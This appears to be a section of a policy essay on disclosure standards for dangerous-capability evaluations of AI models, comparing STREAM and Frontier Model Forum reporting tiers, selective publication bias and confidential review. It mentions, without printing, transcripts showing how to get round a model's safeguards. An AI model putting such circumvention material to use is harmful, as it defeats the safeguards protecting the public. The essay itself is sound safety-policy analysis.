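Chemical and biological testing of AI models has the most developed reporting standards. STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reporting how AI models perform on question benchmarks. They cover details such as the number of questions, the exact model version, which safeguards were active, the uncertainty in the scores, how researchers recruited the human comparison group, and what results would have changed the conclusion. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, and must fully meet all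 28 to count as giving enough information for independent scrutiny. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it clearly.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the standard, which all three reports predated. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, no report met all the criteria.

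STREAM lets developers withhold sensitive details in two ways. They can black out most of an example question as long as readers can still judge its difficulty. McCaslin's own sample hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps but shows roughly how long the missing passages are and gives the question's difficulty as the 54th percentile. Developers can also omit a sensitive detail without losing marks if they give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body provides a statement about it for the report.

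Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, sorts information by audience:

| Audience | What evaluators would normally share |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, type of participants, main findings and limitations, and usually the models tested, example tasks and method of analysis |
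| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and a general account of how the evaluators enhanced the model |
| Only those who need the information to act on it | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private datasets |

A public report on chokepoints could include everything in the first row, because the study's design, sample size, baseline, effect size, uncertainty and limits wouldn't identify a weak point in any real network. Aguirre and colleagues published this kind of information about their hacking trial, along with the names of the models. Vaccaro and colleagues also want developers to publish a separate score for each test condition, which would be just as safe.

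Data on real networks, full answers, and transcripts that show how to get round a model's safeguards belong in the other two rows. Operators should be among the recipients of results about their own networks, because they can reinforce those networks. The Forum suggests that evaluators could share a model's weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Twelve months may be long enough to fix a model, but building new grid equipment can take years.

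The two standards differ most on uplift trials. McCaslin and colleagues advise researchers to disclose as much about the design of the tasks as they safely can. The Forum would keep the detailed methods of uplift studies private or share them only within trusted networks. ISED also starts from a presumption of openness, while the Forum would share information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe. The presumption of openness seems better for methods of finding chokepoints that are tested on invented infrastructure networks, and the Forum's caution seems better for anything tied to a real infrastructure network.

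### The costs of secrecy and of publication

McCaslin and colleagues justify openness partly by citing companies that controlled the evidence about their own products. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. AI developers have similar control when they test their own models and decide what to publish. An outsider who sees only the conclusion can't tell whether a developer withheld the details because they were dangerous or because they were embarrassing.

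Selective publication can mislead readers even if everyone acts in good faith. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were not expected to be published because of security or commercial concerns. Suppose, for illustration, that those three found an average uplift of 40 percentage points and the other 13 found an average of 5. Someone who read only the 13 would think the average uplift was 5 points, but the average across all 16 would be about 12.

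The Forum's approach could add to this bias. The Forum reports that some experts favour more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and that researchers may choose to keep most of the potentially harmful information private when a model has crossed a threshold. Each idea makes sense in a single case, but together they would fill the public record with detailed reassuring studies and brief alarming ones. Readers might also start to treat a lack of detail as a sign of danger, which would partly defeat the purpose of withholding it.

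The case for secrecy is that researchers can release a withheld result later but can't take back a published one. Even a result that contains no instructions can help attackers by showing them that an approach is worth trying, which the Forum calls an attention hazard. This is a good reason to be careful about announcing that a particular model is unusually helpful, at least until the developer has fixed it. Gupta and colleagues, for example, published their radiological result only after Amazon had fixed the model.

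But secrecy is also risky, because an operator who never hears of a weakness can't fix it, and attackers may find it independently. Specific, current facts about a real network are the most dangerous to publish, but they are also the facts operators need most, so it is usually better to share them privately with operators than to publish or withhold them. An effect size from an invented network is much less useful to an attacker, and it is what outsiders most need to judge the risk.

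### Independent review

Confidential review lets someone other than the researchers check the withheld material. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee approve each decision to withhold something. The committee would include the study's lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert in the subject. It would record who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether removing some details would be enough, who may see the material, and when to reconsider the decision. A public log would list the type of material withheld, the review date and the members who signed. The aim is to prevent "selective opacity", in which researchers use danger as an excuse to hide whatever they like.

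The log would be an improvement, because readers would at least know that something was missing. But the committee's form has no questions about whether the material is already available elsewhere or what its other users would lose if it were withheld. RAND considered both in its survey of public maps. A committee using this form might have withheld all of the National Academies' report, or Wang and Rong's paper, which added little to what was already in print.

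*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar check on developers. Outside assessors would write the report, and the developer could correct factual errors and remove only narrowly defined types of information. The assessors would then state whether the removals affected their conclusions. SecureBio already follows much the same rules and doesn't let developers remove results because they are unfavourable. The main difficulty is that developers take part voluntarily, and the paper acknowledges that demands for more detailed reports may put them off.

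The value of such a review depends on what the reviewers can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of information for outside evaluators. Even the minimal level includes the developer's standing instructions to its model, so a reviewer can check whether the model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because it was instructed not to help. For a study of networks, reviewers would also need enough engineering knowledge to notice errors in the simulation.

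Developers can give regulators more detail than they give the public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that reports to regulators should be as complete as reasonably possible, and that confidentiality alone shouldn't justify withholding important safety information from a regulator with the legal authority to see it. The paper covers how companies use AI internally, but its argument applies equally well to uplift studies. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a working group on biological testing that compares how organisations run their tests and bans sensitive information from its meetings. The group can help improve future studies, but it doesn't review individual models, so it can't confirm a result that a developer has withheld.

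Each additional reviewer also makes the material more likely to leak. If each person with access has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten people and 39% with fifty. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British security think tank RUSI, recommends giving reviewers only the access and data they need. Reviewers don't need data on a real network to answer most of the questions outsiders have about an uplift study, such as whether the groups were comparable and whether the scoring was fair.
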